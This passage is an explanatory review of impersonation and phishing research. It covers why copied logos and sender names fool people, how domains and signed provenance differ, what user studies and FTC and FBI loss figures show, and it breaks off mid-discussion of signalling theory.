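# Copied trust signals and verified provenance: what protects people from impersonation

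## What is a borrowed trust signal, and how is its effect measured?

Impersonation is deception in which someone poses as a person or organisation that the target already trusts. Impostors mostly do this by copying marks such as a bank's logo, a ministry's letterhead, a newspaper's layout or an employer's name in the sender line. People use these marks to decide whom they are dealing with, and most of them cost almost nothing to copy. Software makers, banks and social media platforms have therefore introduced marks that depend on an identity check, such as browser certificates, verified badges and signed records attached to photographs. Researchers in computer security, psychology and communication study whether either kind of mark changes who falls for an impostor.

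In an invented example, Dana, a customer of Northfield Bank, gets a text under the name "Northfield", in the same thread as the bank's earlier messages. It says the bank has held a payment of £940 to a new payee and asks her to follow a link to secure her account if she did not authorise it. The link opens a page with the bank's dark green colour, logo and polite tone, a footer of regulatory small print, and a padlock beside the address. The page asks for her username and password. As she enters them, the impostor types them into the real bank's site, and the bank texts her a six-digit code. The fake page then asks for that code.

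The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects fraud reports from across the country, has found that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. Victims move their money to "protect" it, and the FTC (2026) noted in June that the only limit on their loss is often how much they have available.

Almost everything Dana can see is easy to copy. Any visitor can save the logo and colours from the bank's site, and the impostor copied the tone from a real alert. On many phone networks, the sender of a bulk text chooses the name that appears above it. The impostor doesn't need to forge the padlock, because it marks an encrypted connection to whatever address the browser has opened, and the impostor has a valid certificate for its own address.

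The impostor can't control the bank's domain or use its signing key without breaking into the bank's systems. The domain is the registered internet name where only the bank decides what appears. The signing key is a secret number with which the bank can sign emails or files, so that software holding the matching public number can check who signed them. The FBI's usual advice to the public relies on the domain. In *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), the agency asks people to compare any link with the official address and warns of near-identical ones, such as an address ending in .com instead of .gov.

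Official websites often combine trust signals that anyone can copy with ones that are hard to copy. The FTC (2026) press page opens with a small US flag, the words "An official website of the United States government" and a note that the https connection is secure. Anyone can paste the flag and the words onto another page, and any site can have https. Only the .gov ending is hard to get, because the US government reserves it for public bodies.

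### Terms

A trust cue is any visible feature, such as a logo, padlock, sender name or badge, that a person uses to judge whether something is genuine, even if the feature proves nothing. A borrowed trust signal is a trust cue that belongs to one institution and that an impostor displays to pass for that institution. Northfield's logo is an ordinary trust cue on the bank's own site and a borrowed trust signal on the page that Dana opened. The padlock on that page does not fit this definition neatly, because the impostor acquired it legitimately and Dana thinks it proves more than it does.

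Impostors borrow trust signals offline too. The FBI's notice describes some who spoof real agencies' phone numbers and employee names, and others who wear fake police uniforms on video calls or build mock government offices.

Phishing is a deceptive message or website that poses as a trusted party to obtain passwords, money or access. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of 45 phishing studies, describe its most common form as an imitation of the look and content of a legitimate email. Brand spoofing is the imitation of a particular organisation's look or name. Phishing need not imitate a brand, as when a message poses as Dana's sister and asks for money. Brand spoofing can also serve purposes other than phishing, such as spreading a rumour through a fake newspaper page. An FTC (2026) consumer alert from May describes texts that combine the two by demanding overdue road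 tolls in the names of real toll programmes such as EZ-Pass and SunPass.

Provenance is a record of where an item came from and how it was changed. A signed record lets software check the item's source without relying on its appearance.

Such a check can establish authenticity, meaning that an item comes from its stated source. It can't establish credibility, meaning that what the item says deserves belief. Suppose a member of staff at a city transport authority believes a rumour that a bridge has collapsed and posts it from the authority's verified account. The post is authentic but false, so even a perfect identity check would pass it. The same check would catch the thief behind Dana's fake bank page, even if the page carried the sound advice never to share a PIN.

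### Outcomes, from weak to strong evidence of protection

Researchers who study trust cues record widely different outcomes. The table orders the most common ones by how much each reveals about whether a mark protects people.

| Outcome | How a researcher might record it for Dana | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a mark | Eye tracking, or a question afterwards about whether she saw the padlock | Whether she knows what it means |
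| Understanding it | She explains what the padlock certifies | Whether she applies the knowledge when in a hurry |
| Stated trust | She rates the page from 1 to 7 | Whether she would rate a fake just as highly |
| Discernment | The gap between her trust in genuine pages and in fake ones | Whether fewer fakes fool her |
| Clicking or entering a password | A log of what she opened and typed | Whether harm followed |
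| Money lost | Bank records or a fraud report | Which mark, if any, made the difference |

Clicking a link and typing a password are only loosely comparable outcomes. Someone who opens the link and then closes the page has usually lost little, while someone who types a password has given away access to the account. A study that counts only clicks overstates the harm, and it can also miss the effect of a trust signal that influences people on the web page, after they click.

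Stated trust is the outcome most likely to mislead. Suppose people look at 100 genuine bank pages and 100 fake ones, and then a new seal appears on some of the pages.

| Situation | Genuine pages trusted | Fake pages trusted | Discernment | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seal | 60 | 30 | 30 | 65% |
| Seal on genuine pages, copied onto fakes | 75 | 45 | 30 | 65% |
| Seal on genuine pages only | 75 | 30 | 45 | 72.5% |
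| Seal on genuine pages only, and people grow wary of pages without it | 60 | 15 | 45 | 72.5% |

Once impostors copy the seal, average trust rises from 45 pages in 100 to 60. This would look like a success in a survey of average trust, but discernment hasn't changed. The seal protects nobody, and people trust 15 more of every 100 fakes.

The last two rows have the same discernment and the same share of correct judgements, but people fall for fewer fakes only in the last. In the row above it, they trust the real bank more often and fall for as many fakes as before. With equal numbers of genuine and fake items, the share judged correctly is one half plus half the discernment, so both scores rise whether people accept more genuine items or reject more fakes. Readers therefore need the figure for fakes on its own to tell whether a mark protects people. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*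 (Baki and Verma, 2021) reviewed 82 papers and found that some give accuracy on phishing and legitimate items separately, while others give one combined figure. Forty-five of the 82 did not report enough data to calculate an effect size.

Some researchers use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the general readiness to say yes. If G and F are the shares of genuine and fake items that people trust, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, then sensitivity is d′ = z(G) − z(F). In the example, sensitivity is almost unchanged, at 0.78 without the seal and 0.80 with the copied seal. The criterion, c = −(z(G) + z(F))/2, falls from 0.14 to −0.27, which means that people go from leaning slightly towards suspicion to leaning towards trust. *Quantifying Susceptibility to Spear Phishing in a High School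 Environment* (2020) applied the method to 57 students and staff who sorted phishing emails from authentic ones. The participants overrated their own ability to spot the fakes, whatever their technical background. The sample is small, but this result is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's own account of how careful they are.

### What each kind of study can establish

Surveys are cheap, reach many people, and suit questions about what people have noticed or understood, but they are poor evidence of behaviour. Six of the 45 studies that Zhuo and colleagues reviewed measured susceptibility by survey alone, which leaves the results open to response bias. Baki and Verma excluded 34 papers that only asked people how they would act, arguing that such questions measure people's opinions of their own conduct rather than their vulnerability.

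In a role-play or sorting study, participants look at a prepared set of messages, about 40 on average, and judge each one or choose what to do with it. The researcher controls every detail and gets many answers from each person, so this design is good for isolating one cue and measuring discernment. Its weakness is that participants know they are in a study. Zhuo and colleagues point out that this can make them more cautious, or less cautious because their choices have no consequences. The task also makes spotting fakes their main job, whereas Dana was thinking about £940. The messages may also look different from those in a participant's own email program, and a cue that is obvious on the researcher's screen may be tiny on a phone.

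Simulated attacks remove that awareness. An employer or university sends harmless phishing emails to people during their ordinary work and records who clicks or types a password. Zhuo and colleagues rate the method as highly realistic but list its drawbacks. Each person provides little data, so the groups must be large. They call a simulation large if it has more than 1,000 people per group, compared with 300 for a sorting study. The click rate also depends heavily on how convincing and relevant the researchers made the email, so a rate of, say, 12% at one company is hard to compare with 20% at another. A realistic simulation may also have to imitate a real third party, which raises legal and ethical problems.

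A simulated attack is a field experiment only if people are randomly assigned to see different versions. A company that sends every employee the same fake email learns how many click. If it shows a warning banner to a random half, it can attribute the difference in clicks between the halves to the banner. Field experiments give the best evidence that a mark changes behaviour, but they rarely measure the outcome in the last row of the outcomes table, because researchers cannot steal people's savings to test whether a badge would have prevented the loss.

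Deployment data, such as usage logs and fraud reports, covers real criminals and real money, but usually without random assignment, so a change in the data could have several explanations. For example, the FBI's count of phishing and spoofing complaints fell from nearly 300,000 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, according to Strozniak (2026). Better email filtering could explain the fall, as could a move by criminals to other channels or a change in how victims describe what happened to them.

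Differences in study design also help explain why reviews of this field find so much disagreement. Of the 26 studies in Baki and Verma's review that tested whether age affects susceptibility, 14 found no significant relationship and nine found younger people more vulnerable.

### Official figures for impersonation losses

The FTC received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with reported losses of $3.5 billion. Business and government impersonation, the two kinds that rely most on institutional marks, accounted for a little over half of those losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the public reports online crime, keeps its own count of government impersonation complaints, which rose from about 17,300 in 2024 to nearly 32,500 in 2025, according to GovExec's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026).

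| Reported losses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Business impersonation, FTC | $866 million | nearly $1 billion |
| Government impersonation, FTC | $789 million | about $920 million |
| Government impersonation, FBI | about $405 million | $798 million |

The newest official figures are from the FBI's September 2026 notice, which reports nearly 61,000 complaints of law enforcement or government impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, and more than $1.6 billion in losses. If that total covers the same category as the annual one, losses in the first seven months of 2026 were about equal to those in all of 2025.

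The two agencies' figures cannot be added to get a national total, because the FTC's database includes reports from the FBI's centre and a sum would count some victims twice. Government impersonation losses rose by about 17% on the FTC's count and almost doubled on the FBI's, which suggests that part of any year's change reflects who reports and where. The FBI does not give a single figure for business impersonation. Its brochure lists $3 billion lost in 2025 to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses by email as a manager or supplier, and $2.1 billion to fake technical or customer support.

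Most victims never appear in these figures. In *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams*, Bagdoyan (2026) testified for the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, that federal agencies have no shared definition of a scam and no joint estimate of the losses. He cited a Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave a lower figure in its testimony, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), where 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles consumer complaints. After adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimated that all fraud in 2024 cost up to $195.9 billion, compared with reported losses of just over $12 billion.

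Such adjustments are rough. People aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud in 2025, and the FTC estimates the true cost at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, quotes the agency's caveat that the figures carry "a considerable degree of uncertainty". They also cover every kind of fraud, so nobody can use them to scale up impersonation losses alone.

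The FBI's complaint form has no field for the type of scam, so analysts work it out from the victim's written account. The published totals do not separate victims who trusted a copied logo from those who trusted a spoofed phone number, and the FBI says government impostors mostly make contact by phone, where there is no logo to copy. The agencies also do not know how many people received the same message as Dana and deleted it. Without that number, the totals cannot show what share of recipients were deceived, and a fall in losses after a new badge launches could simply mean that criminals sent fewer messages.

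## Which visual cues do people use to judge a message or website?

Studies broadly agree that people judge a page mainly by how it looks and whether its request seems plausible, both of which an impostor controls. Researchers ask participants to judge genuine and fake items, and record their verdicts, their reasons, what they click and sometimes where they look. Many of the studies are small, and most participants were students or paid online volunteers.

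### Two experiments from 2006

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, collected a large set of real phishing attacks and formed hypotheses about why each trick worked. They tested these by showing 22 people 20 websites and asking which were fraudulent and why. Participants misjudged about four sites in ten. Dhamija said in an interview with The Register, *Phishing with Rachna Dhamija* (2006), that the best fake fooled 90% of them. Almost a quarter of the participants did not look at the address bar, the padlock or any other cue in the browser. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), who used a similar method in *Why phishing still works*, note that only 5 of the 22 knew where the browser displayed its padlock. Some had not known that websites could be faked.

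*Deceit and Deception*, by Tsow and Jakobsson, describes a larger experiment, run in October 2006 with 398 Indiana University students from an introductory computing course. Each student rated screenshots of six emails and six web pages from 1 (certainly phishing) to 5 (certainly not phishing). Most screenshots had two versions that differed in one or two features. The researchers randomly assigned students to a version, so any reliable difference in ratings came from those features.

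| Screenshot | Change | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine email from a card company | Added a footer of small print | 3.05 | 3.66 |
| Genuine payment notice from a bank | Added glossier graphics | 3.40 | 3.76 |
| Fake bank email about a new type of PIN | Added glossier graphics | 3.18 | 3.19 |
| Genuine login page for an AT&T credit card | Changed the address from `accountonline.com` to `attuniversalcard.com` | 2.76 | 3.25 |
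| Genuine credit union home page | Toned down prominent phishing warnings | 3.37 | 3.69 |

The small print made the biggest difference, although anyone can paste a footer into an email. Students trusted the real credit union page less when it warned them about a real attack, which is awkward for honest institutions.

Students paid attention to web addresses, but mainly to whether the words in the address matched those on the page. AT&T's real login page scored worse at its real address than at an unused one that contained the card's name. At its real address, it also scored worse than a fake Wells Fargo page at `www-wellsfargo.com`, where a hyphen replaces the usual dot. The fake page averaged 3.17, and its score rose when the researchers added encryption and a security company's seal.

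The story in a message mattered too. Laptop batteries had been catching fire that year, and a fake Dell email about a battery recall scored 3.61, about as high as the best-rated genuine emails. A genuine notice about a legal settlement with Netflix, a long block of text without a logo or greeting, scored only 2.72. Tsow and Jakobsson concluded that people rely on a message's design when its story is weak and on the story when it is strong. They proposed this after seeing the results and had not planned to vary the strength of the story, so the explanation is plausible but untested. The ratings also measure stated trust in a static picture, and nearly all the students were between 17 and 22.

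### Where people look on a web page

Alsharnouby and colleagues studied whether nine years of better browsers and public warnings had helped people spot phishing. They asked 21 people, most of them from Carleton University in Canada, to judge 24 websites, 14 of them fake, and explain each decision. An eye tracker recorded where on the screen they looked. The fakes included copies of five Canadian banks, the university's student portal and PayPal. The researchers told participants what phishing was and asked them to look for it, so they probably did better than they would have at home.

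Participants correctly identified 53% of the fake sites and 79% of the genuine ones. They showed some skill but also a strong tendency to trust, since they trusted 79% of genuine sites and 47% of fake ones, a discernment of 32 percentage points. The paper compares the 53% figure to guessing, which is too harsh because someone who guessed would also reject half the genuine sites. Participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, averaging 4.25 out of 5.

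On average, participants spent 85% of their viewing time on the page's content, 6% on the parts of the browser that carry security information, such as the address and the padlock, and 9% on the rest of the browser's frame. Those who looked more at the frame scored better (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match). The study had only 21 participants, and the correlation can't show that looking at the frame caused the better scores, since people who understand web addresses have more reason to look at them.

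People's explanations make the 53% look less impressive. Two of the fake pages used the address `cartelon.ca` instead of the university's `carleton.ca`, and only three of the 21 participants noticed. More than a third still called each page a fake, often for the wrong reasons. Some said the content was out of date, although it was identical to the real site's. Many of the fake pages also linked to the real site, and participants commonly clicked through, inspected the real site and judged the fake one genuine.

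Judging by appearance was by far the most popular strategy. One participant kept repeating, "this is what I would expect a banking website to look like". About half failed to spot the fake version of their own bank's site, so familiarity did not protect people. The three people with the best results looked the organisation up in a search engine, compared the address and the page with what they found, and tested whether menus and forms worked. Few people would do all this for every page they visit.

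Nearly everyone (95%) caught a page that asked for the visitor's credit card number, supposedly to check whether criminals had stolen it. The page carried a card company's logo but imitated no organisation. People found the request suspicious, which suggests that a strange request is easier to spot than a strange address.

### The domain name and how people misread it

An impostor can easily copy any part of a web page except its domain. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) identifies the registrable domain as the most useful part of an address for detecting phishing, because it typically shows who controls the site. The registrable domain is the ending, such as .com or .co.uk, plus the name directly to its left. Whoever registers it can put any words in front of it for free.

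Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators*, use the address `https://bank.com.acct.balanc.es` as an example. To find out who controls it:

1. Ignore `https://`.
2. Stop at the first single slash after that. This address has none, so the whole of `bank.com.acct.balanc.es` counts.
3. Start from the right. The ending is `.es`, the code for Spain.
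4. Add the name to its left. The registrable domain is `balanc.es`.
5. Disregard everything further left. The owner of `balanc.es` typed `bank.com.acct`, and it has no connection with the owner of `bank.com`.

English readers read a web address from the left, where the impostor has put the familiar name. Taking the last two parts of the address's domain name to find the registered domain fails for endings such as .co.uk, which have two parts themselves. Browsers handle these by checking a list of endings that is too long for anyone to memorise.

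A person who finds the domain must also know which domain the institution uses. The students who distrusted AT&T's real login page had no way of knowing that `accountonline.com` was genuine. An impostor can also register a domain that resembles the real one, as with `cartelon.ca`.

Reynolds and colleagues tested 94 American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant saw about 19 web addresses, without any web page, and wrote down which site each led to. They correctly identified 93% of real addresses but only 40% of disguised ones. The researchers marked answers generously, accepting the name of the organisation, the domain or a remark that the address was a fake.

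| Disguise | Example | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | The organisation's real address | 93% |
| Misspelling | `twittter.com` | 70% |
| Similar letters from another alphabet | "paypal" with a Greek letter in place of each p | 53% |
| Familiar name after the slash | `connection22.co/facebook.com` | 40% |
| "Secure" added to a familiar name | `secure-gmail.com` | 36% |
| Familiar address placed in front of the real domain | `bofa.com.sign-in.info` | 31% |
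| Long string of characters in front of the real domain | A familiar address followed by dozens of random letters | 26% |

Misspellings, which public advice often mentions, were the easiest disguise to spot. People did worst when they had to know which part of an address matters. Most participants (73%) mainly searched the address for an organisation's name, and only 16% mainly looked for the domain. Searching for a name works well on real addresses, which helps explain the 93%, but fails when an impostor has put the name in a fake address. Participants who looked for the domain did better, but their median accuracy was still only 62.5%.

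About two-thirds of the addresses in this test were disguised, far more than anyone sees in daily life, and some of the disguises were extreme. The 40% therefore measures how well people read difficult addresses, not how often they fall for fakes.

### Highlighting the domain

Browser makers tried to help by showing the domain in black and the rest of the address in grey. This only works if people look at the address bar, recognise the right domain and use it to judge the site. Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017) tested these assumptions in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?* because the only earlier formal study had no comparison group without highlighting.

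In their first experiment, 320 people on Mechanical Turk rated screenshots of login pages, half of which had fake addresses. They first judged six pages using any information they liked, then six more after being told to focus on the address bar. Each person saw the domain highlighted in one of the two rounds.

| Ratings of fake pages | Domain highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Any information: rated unsafe | 26% | 25% |
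| Any information: rated safe | 48% | 50% |
| Told to use the address bar: rated unsafe | 46% | 37% |
| Told to use the address bar: rated safe | 30% | 33% |

Highlighting made no statistically reliable difference. It might help people who are already looking at the address, given the nine-point gap in the third row, but sensitivity (d′), which corrects for a general lean towards trust or suspicion, was almost identical in that round at 0.37 and 0.36. The instruction had a larger effect, raising the share of people who rated the fakes unsafe from 26% to 42%, while ratings of genuine pages hardly changed. But everyone received the instruction in the second round, so practice or growing suspicion may account for part of the improvement.

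A second experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students. The instruction raised the share of time they spent looking at the address bar from between 5% and 10% to at least 25%, and the share who rated the fakes unsafe rose from 16% to 59%. Gaze maps indicated that highlighting the domain drew their eyes towards it, but it did not improve their judgements. When asked afterwards, 27 of the 32 did not understand what the highlighting was for. Without highlighting, students viewing fake pages looked mostly at the far left of the address bar, where the padlock sits.

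Reynolds and colleagues reached a slightly different result. Participants given a set of display aids that included highlighting identified 61% of addresses correctly, compared with 56% for the others. The two findings are compatible because the aids also removed misleading text and decoded disguised characters, so highlighting may have contributed little, and participants had no web page to distract them. The evidence for even this small gain is weaker than it looks, since the significance test treated each of the 1,723 answers as independent although they came from only 94 people.

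### Senders, logos and links in an inbox

Email adds another cue, the sender line, which contains a name and an address. The sender can choose any name, so an impostor can type "Northfield Bank". The address is much more useful because its domain narrows down who sent the message, provided that the mail system has checked the domain and the recipient reads it.

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, tested people who did not know the study was about phishing. They had 115 university students and staff play temporary office workers and handle an inbox of 20 or 30 emails in 15 minutes. Four of the emails were phishing messages, tailored to the scenario with the help of a language model. Participants counted as deceived if they entered their details on the fake page or opened the attachment. Only one of the 115 avoided being deceived by any of the four, and 23 fell for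 all of them.

The rates varied widely between the four emails:

- 30% fell for a request for credit card details.
- 70% fell for a message that imitated Google's file-sharing notice.
- 82% fell for a request for their university login.
- 88% opened the attachment in an email whose sender's name fitted the scenario.

Several people said that they distrusted anything involving money, but few seemed to regard a password as equally sensitive.

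Among the 78 participants with usable eye-tracking data, those who spent at least two seconds on the sender's details in more of the phishing emails tended to fall for fewer of them (a correlation of −0.36). Looking at the web address in the browser after clicking made no measurable difference. By then people were looking at a familiar-looking page, and one of the fake addresses, `docs-google.online`, differed from the real one mainly in its punctuation and ending.

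On a computer, a person can also check a link before clicking by resting the pointer on it, so that the email program shows the real destination. The researchers recorded only two occasions when a participant did this and looked at the result, and both times the participant reported the email as phishing. Two cases are too few to show whether the check helps, but they do show that hardly anyone used it, even though public advice often recommends it.

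Many decisions took only seconds. People who gave up their Google password had spent an average of 2.5 seconds on the email before they clicked. Those who clicked but then stopped had spent an average of 6.6 seconds, but there were only six of them.

Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Forest or trees?*, used a different method, the information board, which comes from research on how people choose between products. They blurred every email and labelled its parts, such as the logo, greeting, sender's address and sign-off. Participants clicked on one part at a time to make it readable, so the researchers could record which parts each person looked at and for how long. The 87 participants, recruited online, knew they were looking for phishing and correctly identified about 80% of the genuine emails and about 80% of the fake ones.

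People who spent longer on logos and greetings were worse at recognising genuine emails, and people who spent longer on sign-offs were better. For phishing emails, the time people spent on any one part did not predict whether they spotted the fake. The researchers suggest that people judge a phishing email as a whole, and they advise paying least attention to logos and greetings. The evidence doesn't fully support that advice, because longer looks at logos and greetings were linked to worse recognition only for genuine emails. People who were already unsure may also have looked at the logo for longer.

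The two studies' findings on the sender's address seem to conflict. In the inbox study, people who looked at the sender fell for fewer fakes. In the information-board study, participants spotted 75% of the phishing emails when they opened the sender's address and 97% when they didn't. The instructions may explain the difference. Nobody had mentioned phishing in the inbox study, so people who looked at the sender for a long time had probably already become suspicious. In the information-board study, everyone was suspicious from the start, and people needed the address only when the rest of the email had left them in doubt. Neither team randomly assigned participants to check the sender, so neither result shows whether checking helps.

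McAlaney and Hills (2020), in *Understanding Phishing Email Processing and Perceived Trustworthiness Through Eye Tracking*, also found no clear relation between how long people looked at misspellings or threats in an email and how much they trusted it. They showed 22 psychology students 32 emails for ten seconds each, and the students did trust emails with these warning signs less. People can notice a misspelling in an instant, so how long they look at a cue is a poor measure of whether they used it.

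### What people say they check

People describe themselves as more careful than their behaviour suggests. The table sets their statements beside what researchers recorded.

| Cue | What people said | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 91 of 94 said they knew how to read one (Reynolds and colleagues) | The same people misread 60% of disguised addresses |
| Web address on a page | 14 of 21 said they had used it at least once (Alsharnouby and colleagues) | All 21 looked at the address bar, and three noticed the misspelled university name |
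| Destination of a link | 73 of 94 said they checked it on a computer (Reynolds and colleagues) | Two recorded checks in the inbox study (Zhuo and colleagues) |
| Sender | Gave trust in the sender as the reason for 94 of their mistakes (Zhuo and colleagues) | In only 10 of the 94 had they spent more than two seconds on the sender's details |

The third row compares different people in different settings, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The last row is stronger evidence because it compares people with themselves. The participants had mostly trusted a name they had barely glanced at.

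After the inbox study, the researchers told participants about the phishing emails and asked them to circle anything suspicious on paper copies. Participants circled the sender in 290 of 408 cases, so most knew in principle where to look, but they had not looked there while they were busy with other work.

In *Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web*, Kelley and Bertenthal (2015) asked 173 people to decide quickly whether to log in to 16 simulated websites, some with the wrong domain and some without encryption. The 32 participants who did best on a test of technical knowledge chose correctly on 88% of the secure sites but only 59% of the insecure ones. Technically knowledgeable people were better than others at spotting a wrong domain, but no better at noticing missing encryption.

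The payment rules exaggerated participants' readiness to log in. The bonus shrank with time, and participants lost 20 seconds for turning away from a secure site but only 10 for logging in to an insecure one, so a sensible participant who was unsure would log in. Real life has a similar imbalance, however, since turning away from a genuine bank page wastes time immediately, while most pages people visit are harmless.

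People often say they rely on cues that don't show whether a message or website is genuine. When participants in Reynolds and colleagues' study explained how they knew that a link was safe, they most often mentioned https (27 of 94), which shows that the connection is encrypted but not who is at the other end. None of the participants in the eye-tracking study at Carleton could explain how a fake site could also have https.

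### Cues ranked by use and by diagnostic value

Diagnostic value is how well a cue separates genuine items from fakes when a person reads it correctly. Both rankings are approximate because each team measured use differently and no study compared all six cues. The ranking by diagnostic value is based mainly on how hard each cue is to copy.

| Cue | Rank by use | Rank by diagnostic value | Weak points in the evidence |
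|---|---|---|---|
| Overall look, including logo, layout and small print | 1 | 6 | The figure of 85% of viewing time comes from 21 people in 2015, and the small-print result from students in 2006 |
| The story and what the message asks for | 2 | 4 | Researchers inferred the effect of the story afterwards, and people treat card numbers and passwords differently |
| Sender's name and address | 3 | 3 for the address, 6 for the name | Studies conflict on whether people who check the sender do better |
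| Domain in the browser's address bar | 4 | 1 | Studies conflict slightly on display aids, and people must know the right domain |
| Https and padlock | 5 | 5 | People mention them often but look at them briefly |
| Domain behind a link, before clicking | 6 | 2 | The evidence on use is two recorded checks in one study, and a link can redirect to another site |

The cue that people use most is the easiest to copy, and the most informative one comes fourth.

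All the eye-tracking studies used desktop or laptop-style screens, and the information-board study excluded phones. But 86 of the 94 people in the web address study said they mainly browsed on a phone, and only 50 of the 94 said they checked where links led when using one. Phones have less room for long addresses and usually no pointer to rest on a link. The desktop studies may therefore overstate how much of the domain people see.

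## Why do copied institutional marks work, and what has generative AI changed?

People rely on logos and familiar layouts, even though anyone can copy them, because most messages that look official are official. Suppose Dana gets 300 official-looking messages a year, six of them fake. If she trusts them all, she is right 98% of the time. If she checked each one for two minutes, she would spend ten hours a year to catch six fakes.

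The logo contributes very little to that 98%. If it appears on 95% of genuine messages and 90% of fakes, seeing it multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by 95/90, so Dana's odds rise only from 49 to 1 to about 52 to 1. She is right because fakes are rare, but it looks to her as though the logo works. An institution that sends a lot of genuine mail in one style strengthens this impression, which helps impostors who copy the style.

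### How trust passes from an institution to a copy

Trust transfer means extending the trust one has in a known party to something unfamiliar that seems to belong to it. For Dana it happens in three steps:

1. Years of correct statements and working payments give her good reason to trust Northfield Bank.
2. The fake page carries the bank's name and colours, so she takes it for the bank's page.
3. She treats the page's request for her password as the bank's request.

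The mistake is in the second step, which takes the least thought.

In *Social Phishing* (2005), Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues measured how much a trusted name adds to a phishing email's success. In April 2005 they emailed Indiana University students a link to a page, clearly outside the university's domain, that asked for their university username and password. For 487 students, the message seemed to come from a friend identified from public social network pages. Another 94 got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system without storing it, so they counted working passwords and not just clicks.

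Of the students who heard from a "friend", 349 (72%; 95% confidence interval 68–76%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%; 9–23%) of those who heard from the stranger. The students' trust in the friend carried over to the login page, although the friend's name was no evidence of who ran it. The researchers suspect that the stranger's university address helped to produce the 16%, in which case a borrowed institutional name influenced students in both groups.

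Many recipients had taken the sender line as proof of who sent the message. They later insisted that the researchers must have broken into their email accounts, because they could think of no other way for a friend's name to appear there. The participants were all aged 18 to 24 and had posted a lot about themselves online, so the 72% is not an estimate for the general public.

How much trust transfers depends on whose name the impostor borrows. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan*, Bukhsh, Daneva and van Sinderen (2025) asked 164 people to sort 43 emails, 28 of them phishing. Fakes of Gmail and LinkedIn fooled people more than fakes of government bodies, which the researchers had expected to fool people most. The researchers recruited through Facebook and Instagram, so their participants probably get many genuine notices from online services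 and may have found those fakes more ordinary.

A phishing email can work without a major institution's name. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent each of 1,350 students one of three phishing emails. Of the recipients, 45% clicked in the email that used PayPal's name, 42% in the one that used the name of the university's IT department, and 78% in one about Quadmania, a campus festival. The emails differed in more than the name, so the gap can't be attributed to the names alone.

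### Authority and urgency

Field evidence is mixed on whether authority and urgency help an impostor, though public advice treats both as classic warning signs. Authority should help because ignoring a manager or a tax office can have consequences, which makes refusal feel risky. Urgency should help because people spend less time checking.

In the best-known workplace study, employees were more likely to click on simulated phishing emails that contained authority cues. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, rated nine emails for authority and urgency after an organisation had sent them to about 62,000 employees over six weeks. The number of employees was large, but the study compared only nine emails, which differed in many other ways. Jagatic and colleagues cite an older test at the West Point military academy, where 80% of 400 cadets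 followed a link about their grades from a fictitious colonel. The test had no matching email from someone of lower rank, so we can't tell how much the colonel's rank mattered.

However, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier field test with 2,624 students in which authority lowered compliance. One possible explanation is that authority works on people who answer to the supposed sender, as cadets and employees do, but none of these studies tested it. Researchers also disagree about whether urgency or authority is the stronger cue. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* contrasts a study in which urgency drew more responses with earlier work that ranked authority first.

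Urgency can also make people suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working adults in the US to judge phishing emails and explain their reactions. In 82 comments about urgency, participants described it as making an email more convincing 43 times and more suspicious 39 times. Years of warnings about pressure tactics may have taught some people to treat urgency as a sign of fraud.

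An impostor can also succeed without urgency. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long workplace test in 2024 in which employees received one simulated phishing email a month. The third most successful was a personalised, non-urgent request to update details held by the human resources department, which deceived 10.8% of recipients. Another email in the same department's name, with general news about saving on taxes, deceived 6.3%.

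Hydari and colleagues offer a reason why rankings of cues keep changing. They analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails that a US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.5% of the emails. When an email led to a request for a password, they gave it 3.0% of the time. The researchers coded each campaign's email for cues such as authority, urgency, curiosity and money, then estimated how much a click on one email raised the chance of a click on the next. The increase was 4.1 percentage points when the two emails shared no cues and 11.1 points when their cues were identical. People seem to be susceptible to particular cues, so a cue's average effect across a workforce depends on who works there.

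Most repeat clicking in these data came from lasting differences between employees. The researchers estimated the effect of the earlier click itself at 1.4 to 7.1 points.

### When a mark keeps impostors out

Signalling theory, set out by the economist Michael Spence in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), explains why some marks are reliable and others are not. In his model, an employer can't see whether an applicant's work is worth 1 or 2. Schooling of length y costs the weaker applicant y and the stronger one y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with schooling of at least y* and 1 to everyone else.

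- The weaker applicant stays away if 2 − y* < 1, which means y* > 1.
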